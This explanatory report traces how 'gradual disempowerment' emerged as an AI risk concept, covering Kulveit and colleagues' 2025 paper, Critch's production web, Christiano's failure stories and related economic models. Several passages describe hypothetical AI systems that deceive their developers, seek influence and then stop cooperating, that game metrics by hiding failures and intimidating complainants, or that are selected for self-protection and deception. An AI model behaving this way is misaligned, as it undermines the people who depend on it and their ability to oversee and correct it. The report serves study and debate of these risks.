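# How gradual disempowerment became a recognized AI safety priority in 2025

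## What is gradual disempowerment, and how does it differ from an AI takeover?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the people who now do the work and make the decisions. It can happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) named the process and presented it as an alternative to the scenario that AI safety researchers more often discussed, in which AI systems turn on people and take control.

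Suppose a financial firm hands its trading to an AI system because the system trades better than the firm's staff. Its competitors lose business and buy similar systems. *Gradual disempowerment*, Cody Fenwick's 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a firm like this as a first step and notes that the early adopters feel no loss; they succeed, so others copy them. Later a board tries to overrule its system, and the share price drops because the system had the better strategy. By this point the markets may move too fast for human supervisors to follow, as Kulveit and colleagues also suggest. The regulator therefore buys its own AI system to read the trades and draft the rules. Its officials still sign the rules, but they choose among options the system has prepared, and after some years they no longer understand the system well enough to change what it does.

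Every step in this story is reasonable. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, says that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can leave no human really deciding anything. He names three obstacles to reversing this: the AI systems would have to agree to give back their authority, people may have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Lost skills and high costs are enough to trap the regulator in the trading example, while a refusal by the AI systems would look more like a takeover.

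Finance is only one example. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a hammer maker whose chief executive would rather keep the staff, but a competitor has bought cheaper robots and customers care only about price.

### The basic terms

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what is wanted by the people it should serve. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well as AI systems. They call the economy, culture and the state *societal systems*, meaning large structures that people influence and that shape people's lives. In their usage, an economy that broadly produces what people want is fairly well aligned, even if it is unjust.

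*Single-single alignment* is much narrower. It means that one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants. Every system in the trading example could have it. The firm's system makes money for the firm, the regulator's system drafts workable rules, and people still end up with less say over finance than before. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that societal systems can drift away from human interests while each AI system correctly pursues the goals its own users gave it. Some people expect such well-aligned systems to help their users solve the problem, and 80,000 Hours lists this objection first among the reasons for not worrying.

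In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AI systems deliberately seize control from humans. Most accounts describe this as abrupt, perhaps after the systems have deceived their developers for some time. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces the case for this risk to two ideas: a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gain power. Chin adds that proponents seldom spell out the physical steps from a superintelligent system to a catastrophe.

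Either process could end in an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

### Four threat models

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about. Besides takeover and gradual disempowerment, two others matter here. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In power concentration, a small group of humans gains control at everyone else's expense. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several routes to this, including coups with automated military forces and private wealth so large that its owners can bypass existing institutions.

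Chin rated six catastrophic risks on dimensions such as intent and the number of agents involved. Biological and cyber attacks came out as intentional and the work of a single agent. A takeover was the work of a single AI. Gradual loss of control was unintentional, involved many agents and was non-linear, which means that feedback loops and interactions produce the harm and no single chain of causes explains it. With power concentration added, the four compare roughly like this:

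| Threat model | Who acts | Does anyone intend the outcome? | How fast? | Who loses? | Is there a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People with AI as a weapon or helper | Yes | Fast, once the attack starts | The victims, possibly millions | Yes, the attacker |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems | Usually the AI systems do | Usually abrupt | Humanity as a whole | Yes, the AI systems |
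| Power concentration | A small group of people who command AI systems | Usually | Suddenly, as in a coup, or over years | Almost everyone outside the group | Usually, though the group may hide its methods |
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, states and individuals, each for its own reasons | No | Step by step, with no decisive moment | Potentially everyone, early winners included | No |

Some of the cells in this table are less settled than they look. Chin leaves open whether an AI system must intend the result of a takeover, and requires only that it can make and carry out plans that end in disaster. In gradual disempowerment, people may deserve blame even if no one intends the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have reason to resist some regulation to protect future profits. A company that does so acts knowingly, and may deserve blame for it, without aiming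 to disempower humanity. An OpenAI employee made a similar point in a Harvard lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, arguing that the outcome requires neither a rebellion by AI systems nor owners who wish for it.

Calling the process gradual doesn't mean it is far off, and the researchers who spoke to CBS News did not think it was. A gradual process can also end abruptly. Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which took only minutes but followed years in which firms moved to automated trading. A large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares, which rebounded in less than half an hour. The parallel fits a slow handover that ends in a sudden accident with no attacker behind it. It fits less well with the part of gradual disempowerment that worries people most, because the market recovered quickly and human officials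 were still able to investigate. Chin's category is also slightly different, because it involves small disruptions that weaken a society until some event triggers its collapse, while the process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no such event.

Gradual disempowerment is hardest to distinguish from power concentration. If AI makes most people's labour unnecessary, the same pressures could leave a few people in charge or nobody at all. 80,000 Hours accepts that there is no clean distinction and that many scenarios would involve some of both. It says that under power concentration some humans still hold power even in the extreme case, while gradual disempowerment could continue until no human does. Two people observing the same decade of automation could therefore disagree about which was happening, at least until it became clear whether the people at the top could still overrule their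 own AI systems.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. According to their paper, American consumer spending is about 70% of the country's economic output, so what households want decides much of what firms produce. To use invented growth figures, suppose the economy grows twentyfold, mostly through AI systems trading with and building for each other, while household spending doubles. Every household could be richer than before, but household spending would be only 7% of output. Firms would have much less reason to care what people want, even though the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

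In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In the paper's example, which starts from the same rich economy, AI systems and the firms that run them outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the price of necessities rises beyond what many people can pay. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might still be very cheap, because cognition costs little in such an economy.

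Absolute disempowerment fairly uncontroversially counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and severe enough to threaten survival. Relative disempowerment counts only under the second half of the definition, the loss of what humanity could have achieved. Kulveit and colleagues think it does count, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing, even if nobody's quality of life fell. 80,000 Hours is less sure. Its profile allows that some versions might look like a utopia, where benevolent AI systems run society and people are happy, and it lists the view that disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe among the arguments against working on the problem. The disagreement is about values as much as forecasts. Someone who values human control only as protection from harm can accept a kind and reliable AI steward, but someone who thinks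 people should steer their own civilisation cannot.

### Why tests of individual models fit the problem poorly

According to Kulveit and colleagues, most work on existential risk from AI at the start of 2025 focused on two scenarios: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, and misaligned AI systems that act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. Technical researchers looked for ways to keep AI systems honest or unable to use dangerous capabilities. Governance researchers developed frameworks and norms for testing models for autonomy, misalignment and those capabilities.

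This description comes from people who wanted to direct attention elsewhere, so it needs checking. Chin, writing in September 2025, supports it, reporting that leading AI companies typically based their capability assessments on weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed much the same three areas as the ones on which it had consensus.

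In a capability assessment, testers give one model tasks to see whether it can do something dangerous. They would correctly find nothing wrong with the trading firm's system, which does lawful work well. Gradual disempowerment depends on how many other firms have made the same choice, whether anyone still trains human traders, and whether the regulator could manage without its own system. These are facts about institutions, so the same model could be harmless in one country and contribute to the problem in another.

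Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, reached the same conclusion for RAND. They wrote that existing evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment but leave out structural effects on human decision-making. Because human agency can erode without any single change looking catastrophic, they want organisations to track over time how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision. A head count alone would miss the problem at the regulator, where officials still sign everything. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want to know when AI systems exercise what they call agenda control, by shaping which options reach the human decision-makers.

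Gradual disempowerment is also commercially difficult for developers to address. A developer can remove or block a model's ability to help design a pathogen and still have a product to sell, but the hazard in gradual disempowerment is general competence at useful work, which is what developers are selling. Chin concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and provides for people whose labour it no longer needs.

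Model tests have some use here. Kulveit and colleagues ask for evaluations of how well AI systems can influence people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, all of which bear on culture. But a good score on such a test would be little evidence of whether people still helped run their economy.

### What would count as a recognized priority

Four kinds of evidence seem relevant to judging whether a problem has become a priority, since people can discuss it a great deal without prioritizing it.

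The weakest is a shared name, because adopting one takes no effort. A shared name helps people with the same worry find one another's work, which was hard for earlier authors because they described similar processes under different labels. The name "gradual disempowerment" did spread. Moon and Boudreaux use it, and CBS News explained it to a general audience and traced it to the early 2025 paper.

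Publications are stronger evidence of recognition, especially when reviewers outside the original group accept them and other researchers build on or criticize them. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, published the group's *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Because a position paper argues for a view, its acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth hearing, not that they agreed with it.

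Dedicated jobs and funding are harder to get, because a funder who supports this work has less money for other work. Only jobs, fellowships and grants specifically for this problem should count. General AI safety funding that happens to reach someone interested in the subject is much weaker evidence.

Finally, it matters whether people other than the paper's authors endorsed the concern, and how strongly. Fenwick's profile was out by 4 April 2025, little more than two months after the paper. In it, Fenwick called the problem potentially very important and said more people should work on clarifying it, but also said that 80,000 Hours was very uncertain how likely the various scenarios were. The organisation's profile of extreme power concentration goes much further, placing that problem among the most pressing in the world. Both profiles are labelled "exploratory", so the depth of the organisation's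 research doesn't explain the difference.

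## Who raised the worry before 2025, and how was it received?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers had been describing versions of gradual disempowerment for more than twenty years before it had a name, but they disagreed about the cause. Some thought competition would displace people whatever goals any single machine had, while others thought the trouble would begin with AI systems that pursued the wrong goals. Only some of the earlier texts therefore support the January 2025 paper's claim that the danger remains even when every AI system does what its users want.

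### Competition and wages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the worry in *Existential Risks* (2002). He used the word "whimper" for a future in which civilisation continues, and may even spread through space, while the things people value gradually disappear from it. Evolution could cause this. Some future beings might spend part of their time on music and friendship while others put everything into copying themselves. If music and friendship give no competitive advantage, the copiers will eventually make up almost the whole population without attacking anyone. Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could start the process and people might be unable to stop it afterwards. He said little about present-day firms and governments, and his argument doesn't depend on machines taking people's jobs.

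*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018), by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, started with jobs. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that does both leaves the worker without a more complex task to move to. Korinek and Stiglitz called this worker-replacing technological change.

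Korinek and Stiglitz ended by speculating about machines with superhuman intelligence and a return to the world of Thomas Malthus, who had argued that a growing population competes for limited land until wages barely keep people alive. In their version the growing population is made up of machines, which also need land and energy and could bid up the price of both until human wages no longer bought enough to live on. They didn't treat this as inevitable, since under plausible conditions a government could tax the winners and compensate everyone else. That depends on governments still wanting to do so, which the 2025 paper gave reasons to doubt.

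Another economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more explicit about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises his argument as being that AI which imitates people tends to replace them, where other designs might have made them more productive, and that replaceable people have less bargaining power.

### Christiano's slow failure and his sudden one

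Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, brought a similar worry into AI alignment research in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described two paths to catastrophe, one slow and one that ends suddenly, and doubted that catastrophe would come from a single malicious system that took its makers by surprise. He added that none of the concerns in his two scenarios was new.

The slow story is about measurement. Trial and error works well for a goal that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. It works badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so people get better at achieving measurable goals than other goals. A police force using machine learning can reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but at some point the easiest way to do both is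 to hide failures and intimidate people who complain. Investors may own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect.

For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct, so that job also goes to systems that learn by trial and error and have measurable targets of their own. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people do get richer for some time. Christiano expected educated people to disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong, because the AI systems' purposes might not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

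In the other story, some AI systems seek influence. Developers search through huge numbers of possible programs and keep the ones that score well in training. A program that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing the developers is a good way to gain influence. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he allowed for a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and nothing obeys it.

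Only the slow story resembles gradual disempowerment, and only partly. Christiano presented both stories as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He did not claim that the slow failure would happen with well-aligned systems. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) reports that his follow-up comments suggest he did not mean the slow story to be free of power-seeking. The reviewers analysed a version without power-seeking anyway, partly because many people already thought of the story that way, so the version that later writers remember as a precursor comes to some extent from Christiano's readers.

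In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano also discussed why people couldn't simply change course. He described a collective system, much more powerful than humans, that could stop them from rolling back the changes. By then, he said, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose going back, and most of them would be AI systems.

Within eighteen months of its publication, the post had supplied two of the five catastrophe scenarios for a survey of AI safety researchers. Other researchers wrote clarifications and critiques, and as late as February 2024 one critic argued that the post did not describe an existential risk. A reviewer on the forum where the post appeared found it compelling despite its lack of concrete detail, and singled out the half about influence-seeking as the kind of scenario he was trying to avert.

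The DeepMind reviewers had more specific doubts about the slow half. They thought society's path might be no worse than the one shareholders and corrupt officials would have chosen without AI. They also found it harder to see why people couldn't keep finding acceptable measures if no AI system was working against them, especially with AI to help them reason. But they thought the story was more plausible because familiar examples already exist, such as scientific malpractice and social media that feeds on outrage. These examples support the claim that measures go wrong, but they are weak evidence that people lose the ability to fix them.

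### The production web

In 2020, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, who later co-wrote the January 2025 paper, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES. Critch has said he worked on it because extreme risks from AI seemed neglected relative to their future importance. One risk it described was that unemployment from automation could be a slippery slope to extinction from automation. Critch and Krueger also wanted researchers to study how many people delegate to many AI systems, not just how one person delegates to one system.

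Critch wrote a follow-up post in November 2020 that made the same case without a concrete story of how people might die out. He supplied several the following March. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, called the main one the production web. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many actors. The story goes like this:

1. Competing software companies sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams for them.
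2. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software. Some replace their chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than anyone else, and a small economy of trade grows up among them. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robotic manufacturers can soon meet one another's needs with no input from outside.
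4. One of these firms adapts the assistant to do engineering, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for this trade, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have told them what the firms were doing.
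6. People enjoy a flood of very cheap goods for a time. Once the firms no longer need to appease them, less and less production benefits humans, and industry eventually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

By the fourth step, the web hardly needs human workers. It doesn't need human buyers either, because a mine can sell to a manufacturer that sells robots back to the mine. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) later listed mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, but not healthcare, education or farming, as the industries that such a machine economy would require.

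Critch also explained why nobody intervenes. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. American antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, which is hard to show when everything is cheap. In one variant, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. By the time people want to shut the web down, they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

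Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks survive by automating themselves. In the fastest, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency go through the whole process in little more than a year. The ending is always the same, which was Critch's main point. He called the production web a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. Competitive pressure keeps automation going in a similar way. If one company were aligned or shut down, its competitors would fill the gap, so Critch also wanted to reduce the pressure itself and find less competitive ways for firms to deal with one another.

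The story's steps about adoption are much easier to believe than its last step, in which the firms stop doing what their owners want. This happens because each firm's true objective is an opaque set of parameters, tuned early on to whatever was profitable. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that AI systems aligned with the owners would not let this happen. The DeepMind review recorded this objection as the story's one weakness. It rated the scenario as plausible because fossil fuel companies already behave similarly. It also reported that Critch had clarified in the comments that he saw the central problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, so both alignment and cooperation needed work.

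Critch also credited earlier writers. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had written in 2016 about an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had coined "structural risk" in 2019 for dangers that come from how actors relate to one another. The research group AI Impacts had published a piece in 2020 about a hypothetical deal in which a man called Bob gets a great business, a misaligned AI system gets the future, and everyone else loses.

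Critch's forum profile shows 271 points (weighted votes) and 64 comments for his March 2021 post on the production web, compared with 204 points and 37 comments for his November post. But voting on a forum post takes little effort, and much of the discussion was about whether the story described a separate problem at all.

### Selection, accountability and accumulation

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Bostrom's evolutionary theme to the AI systems that companies and armies choose between. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass traits on, and traits that affect how widely their carriers spread. AI development has all of these, because developers build many variants, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. If systems that deceive people or protect their own operation spread fastest, later systems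 will have more of those traits, even if no developer wanted them.

Hendrycks' argument connects slow displacement with takeover, since competition would eventually produce AI systems that seek power. It is also narrower than Bostrom's, because buyers could reward honest and obedient systems, and the same process would then favour traits that people like.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classified large-scale risks from AI by who would be accountable. Their first category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from automated processes for which nobody in particular is responsible. The production web fits in this category. The classification is useful to lawmakers because most law works by finding a responsible party. A statute that punishes reckless developers would do little about the production web, because there might be no reckless developer to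 prosecute.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh came closest to the later vocabulary in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasted *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms build up and interact. In her accumulative hypothesis, manipulation and surveillance erode trust, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions, and society becomes so fragile that a shock it might have survived ten years earlier causes an irreversible collapse.

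Kasirzadeh gave researchers who study surveillance or disinformation a reason to see their subjects as part of existential risk rather than a distraction from it. However, the mechanism she describes is closer to Chin's category of small disruptions that end in collapse than to gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may run better than ever by their own measures while people's wishes influence them less and less.

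### Critch's forecast

By October 2024 Critch considered the gradual route more likely than the sudden one. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people would survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it and die out from pollution, resource depletion or war, leaving a 15% chance of survival. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

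These numbers are one researcher's judgement in 2024, and they rest on a forecast that AGI would probably arrive before the end of 2029. They also depend on how people would behave. Critch expected 1–10% of humans to tolerate the removal of humanity from the economy, and to gain power from it until AI systems replaced them too. He called this attitude *successionism*, and included people who merely care more about their own short-term goals than about human survival. His evidence came from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to guess that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were fine with human extinction in the service of other goals. Such conversations can show that the attitude exists, but the percentage could change a great deal if he had spoken to a slightly different group.

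Critch's 2024 account also differs from the production web in giving a role to successionists, because nobody in the production web needs to accept the outcome. He described the process as effectively consensual for a small fraction of humanity. An AI system that obeyed these people would be aligned with its users, so better control of AI systems wouldn't solve the problem. One reader of the post asked why industrial displacement would kill people first, since technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans would also make faster deaths easier, by accident or on purpose. This is a good objection to Critch's account of extinction, but it doesn't address the claim that people would already have lost control.

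### Was the worry marginal?

The best evidence of what researchers believed comes from the survey that used Christiano's two stories. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The organisers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, so the typical respondent thought Christiano's slow failure about as likely as the classic story in which a single hostile superintelligence takes over the world. More than two thirds of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence story since entering the field.

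The survey doesn't show that researchers had already accepted gradual disempowerment, because its slow option described AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of the ones people care about. That leaves out systems that do exactly what their users want. Respondents were also very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Still, the slow option was hardly a marginal worry among respondents, who ranked it level with the most famous one in the field. The "other" option had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios people described under it had no public write-up.

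The survey's organisers remarked, however, that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. Critch complained in 2021 that there was almost no overlap between the people who thought technically about existential risk and those who thought technically about processes with many agents. He named one welcome exception, a 2020 paper on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers, but pointed out that a leading co-author was not on DeepMind's safety team.

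*Clarifying AI X-risk*, published in November 2022, showed the priorities of DeepMind's safety team. Of the ten threat models in the accompanying review, eight ended with a misaligned system seeking power. Only the production web and Christiano's slow story ended with many systems interacting in ways that people depend on and can't easily stop. The team agreed that the most likely path to catastrophe from misaligned AI was a system that seeks power and deceives its developers about it. The researchers acknowledged that they had not analysed the case of multiple systems very much, and marked gaps there that they hoped others would fill. The team had limited its question to misaligned AI and its reading to risks with a mainly technical source, so it could not have ranked a catastrophe with obedient AI systems first. This is good evidence of what one important safety team was working on, but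 not of what the other laboratories were doing.

In 2024, Critch wrote that effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, no longer neglected sudden loss of control but still paid too little attention to what happens to human industries after AGI. He had a stake in this assessment, having co-founded a healthcare AI company partly to keep an industry that serves people strong, but his complaint fits the DeepMind material from two years earlier.

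There is much less evidence about funders. Critch, who had this worry, volunteered for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was willing to make grants to businesses in industries that serve people. Neither he nor the survey's organisers counted how much money went to each threat model before 2025. It is fair to say that researchers knew about the slow scenarios and did comparatively little technical work on them, but without such a count there isn't enough evidence to say that funders considered such work and turned it down.

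## What did the January 2025 paper argue?

Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people, and that they could stop serving them once AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply. They argued from incentives rather than experiments, using an economic model and some political history borrowed from other researchers, so their case depends heavily on how well the model and the history apply.

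### Publication and revision

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the paper. According to The Decoder's news report *Study warns*, Kulveit was at Charles University in Prague and Douglas at Telic Research. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had led a team at the AI company Anthropic. The six researchers posted the paper, subtitled *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, on 28 January 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. Two days later they announced it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and Kulveit copied the announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum. Within five hours, a reader there named Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad at all, since the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial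 revolution and most people don't regret it.

The version that the International Conference on Machine Learning published in July has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its abstract differs only slightly from the January one. Kulveit and colleagues now described institutions as aligned with human "preferences" instead of "interests", probably just to make the wording consistent, since the January paper already used "preferences" when it set out its main claims. The two words can still lead to different conclusions. Someone who watches AI-made videos for ten hours a day may be getting what he prefers while harming his interests, and by the July wording the economy that supplies the videos is serving him well.

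The other edit is to a sentence about bad incentives. The January abstract says AI systems may pursue harmful outcomes more aggressively to the extent that institutions already reward them. The July abstract says AI systems may amplify existing misalignments, which expresses the same idea but makes the condition less explicit. Both abstracts conclude only that the process *could* lead to an irreversible loss of human influence and so to an existential catastrophe. The new title therefore sounds more confident than the argument.

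### The six claims

The argument has six steps, which mix observations about the present with predictions:

1. People take part in societal systems that are fairly well aligned at the moment, but nothing guarantees that this will last. This is an empirical claim. Poverty and pollution count against it, but the argument only requires that things could get much worse.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy. *Implicit alignment* comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought. This is an empirical claim too, but a hard one to test, because no society has ever run without human labour.
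3. If the systems come to need people less, people will lose some of both kinds of alignment, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. This is also a prediction, though it starts from the observation that such rewards exist.
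5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. Companies already lobby governments, so the connection is an observed fact. That it will do more harm than good is a prediction.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. This is the conclusion, and it is a prediction.

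The argument depends mostly on the prediction that people will lose influence when institutions stop needing them. If a country could automate nearly all its work and still answer to its voters, the rest of the argument would mostly fail. The claim about connected systems matters because it addresses the obvious objection that people would use one system to repair another. The point about AI systems pursuing bad incentives matters less, since institutions could drift away from human interests even if AI systems didn't do this.

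There is some historical support for implicit alignment. In a separate essay, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) points out that the industrial revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution. Advanced economies responded by building welfare states, with unemployment insurance, pensions, and public education and healthcare. Workers got these things when they had the means to cause serious trouble. It is unclear how much they owed to the need for their labour, to their votes, or to the fear of revolt. These sources of power usually grew together, so it is hard to know what would happen to the power of votes if labour lost its value.

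### The economy

In the economy, explicit alignment depends on implicit alignment. Consumers decide what firms produce by spending money, and most people get their money from wages. Firms that need workers must therefore pay the same public that chooses whether to buy their products. If firms no longer need workers, consumers can still choose what to buy, but they have less money to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that push firms towards AI even if no one wants this outcome. The most familiar is competition, which led the trading firm's rivals to copy it. The next is scale. It takes years to train one surgeon or engineer, but a company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can run.

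Regulation also encourages employers to choose AI over human workers. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, working hours and safety, and they pay taxes on labour. Few equivalent rules apply to AI systems, and legislators are likely to write new ones more slowly than firms adopt the technology. Part of the difference in treatment comes from existing tax policy, so a government could reduce it without restricting AI.

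The last pressure begins before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to do accounting in five years, fewer of them will study accounting, and firms will spend less on training accountants. The shortage of good human accountants then becomes a reason to buy the AI system. Carvalho thinks AI could also overtake people sooner than its own progress would suggest, because the human standard, which economists usually assume is fixed, could fall as AI improves. People who expect to lose to AI may invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to copy.

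#### Why wages could collapse early

Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do everything. The graph comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which presents an economic model that breaks human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises as technology improves.

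The tasks complement one another, so having a great deal of one doesn't make up for having very little of another. At low levels of automation this helps workers. Machines make the easy tasks plentiful, and people move to the hard ones, where their work is in short supply. But as the hard tasks run out, the same number of people crowd into fewer of them. In the model, labour is scarce only while

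automated share of tasks < K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L is the amount of human labour. Beyond that point an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with capital (K) at 4.6, labour (L) at 1 and about 61% of tasks automated. With those values, labour stops being scarce when about 82% of tasks are automated. Their equations imply that, if nobody invests in new machines before then, output rises by about 31% while wages fall by about 64%. Workers' share of output falls from 66% to 18%, even though the economy still needs them for almost a fifth of its tasks.

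In reality firms would invest, and more machines make human labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment, and they simulated four versions of the race:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
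| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of difficult tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The graph in the January paper matches the baseline AGI scenario. It is a fair illustration of how wages could collapse, but it isn't a forecast. The same model also produces a scenario in which wages never stop growing. Which one occurs depends on whether the difficulty of the tasks people can do has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh take a limit seriously because the human brain has finite computing power. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the scenarios, Korinek cautiously concludes from their differences that economic policy should be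 able to adapt.

In Korinek and Suh's model, societies might also keep some jobs for people even when machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages keep growing even after full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation also helps workers, but it means giving up a growing fraction of output. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition applies here, because a country that accepted this loss would fall further behind its rivals every year.

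### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs, art and political ideologies. They see it as evolving, because people copy some ideas and drop others. Until now, an idea has survived only if somebody thought of it, others repeated it, and enough people found it worth keeping, so a creed that told all its followers to stop eating would soon die out.

This protection is weak. Ideas that lead to wars or persecution have spread widely, because an idea can harm many people and still leave enough of them to pass it on. But the protection does limit how much harm a spreading idea can do, even when nobody is trying to protect anyone.

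The printing press and social media changed how quickly ideas spread and which ones did well, but people still wrote and read the pamphlets and posts. AI can take over creating, spreading and selecting culture. In music, for example, an AI system can write a thousand songs in the time a band needs to write one. Other systems can spread the songs by recommending them in conversation or putting them in videos. Others can choose songs for playlists, and the chosen songs become the examples from which the next ones are made. Listeners still have some influence because the systems measure what they play and skip, but a skip contains much less information than a musician's opinion of what is worth singing about.

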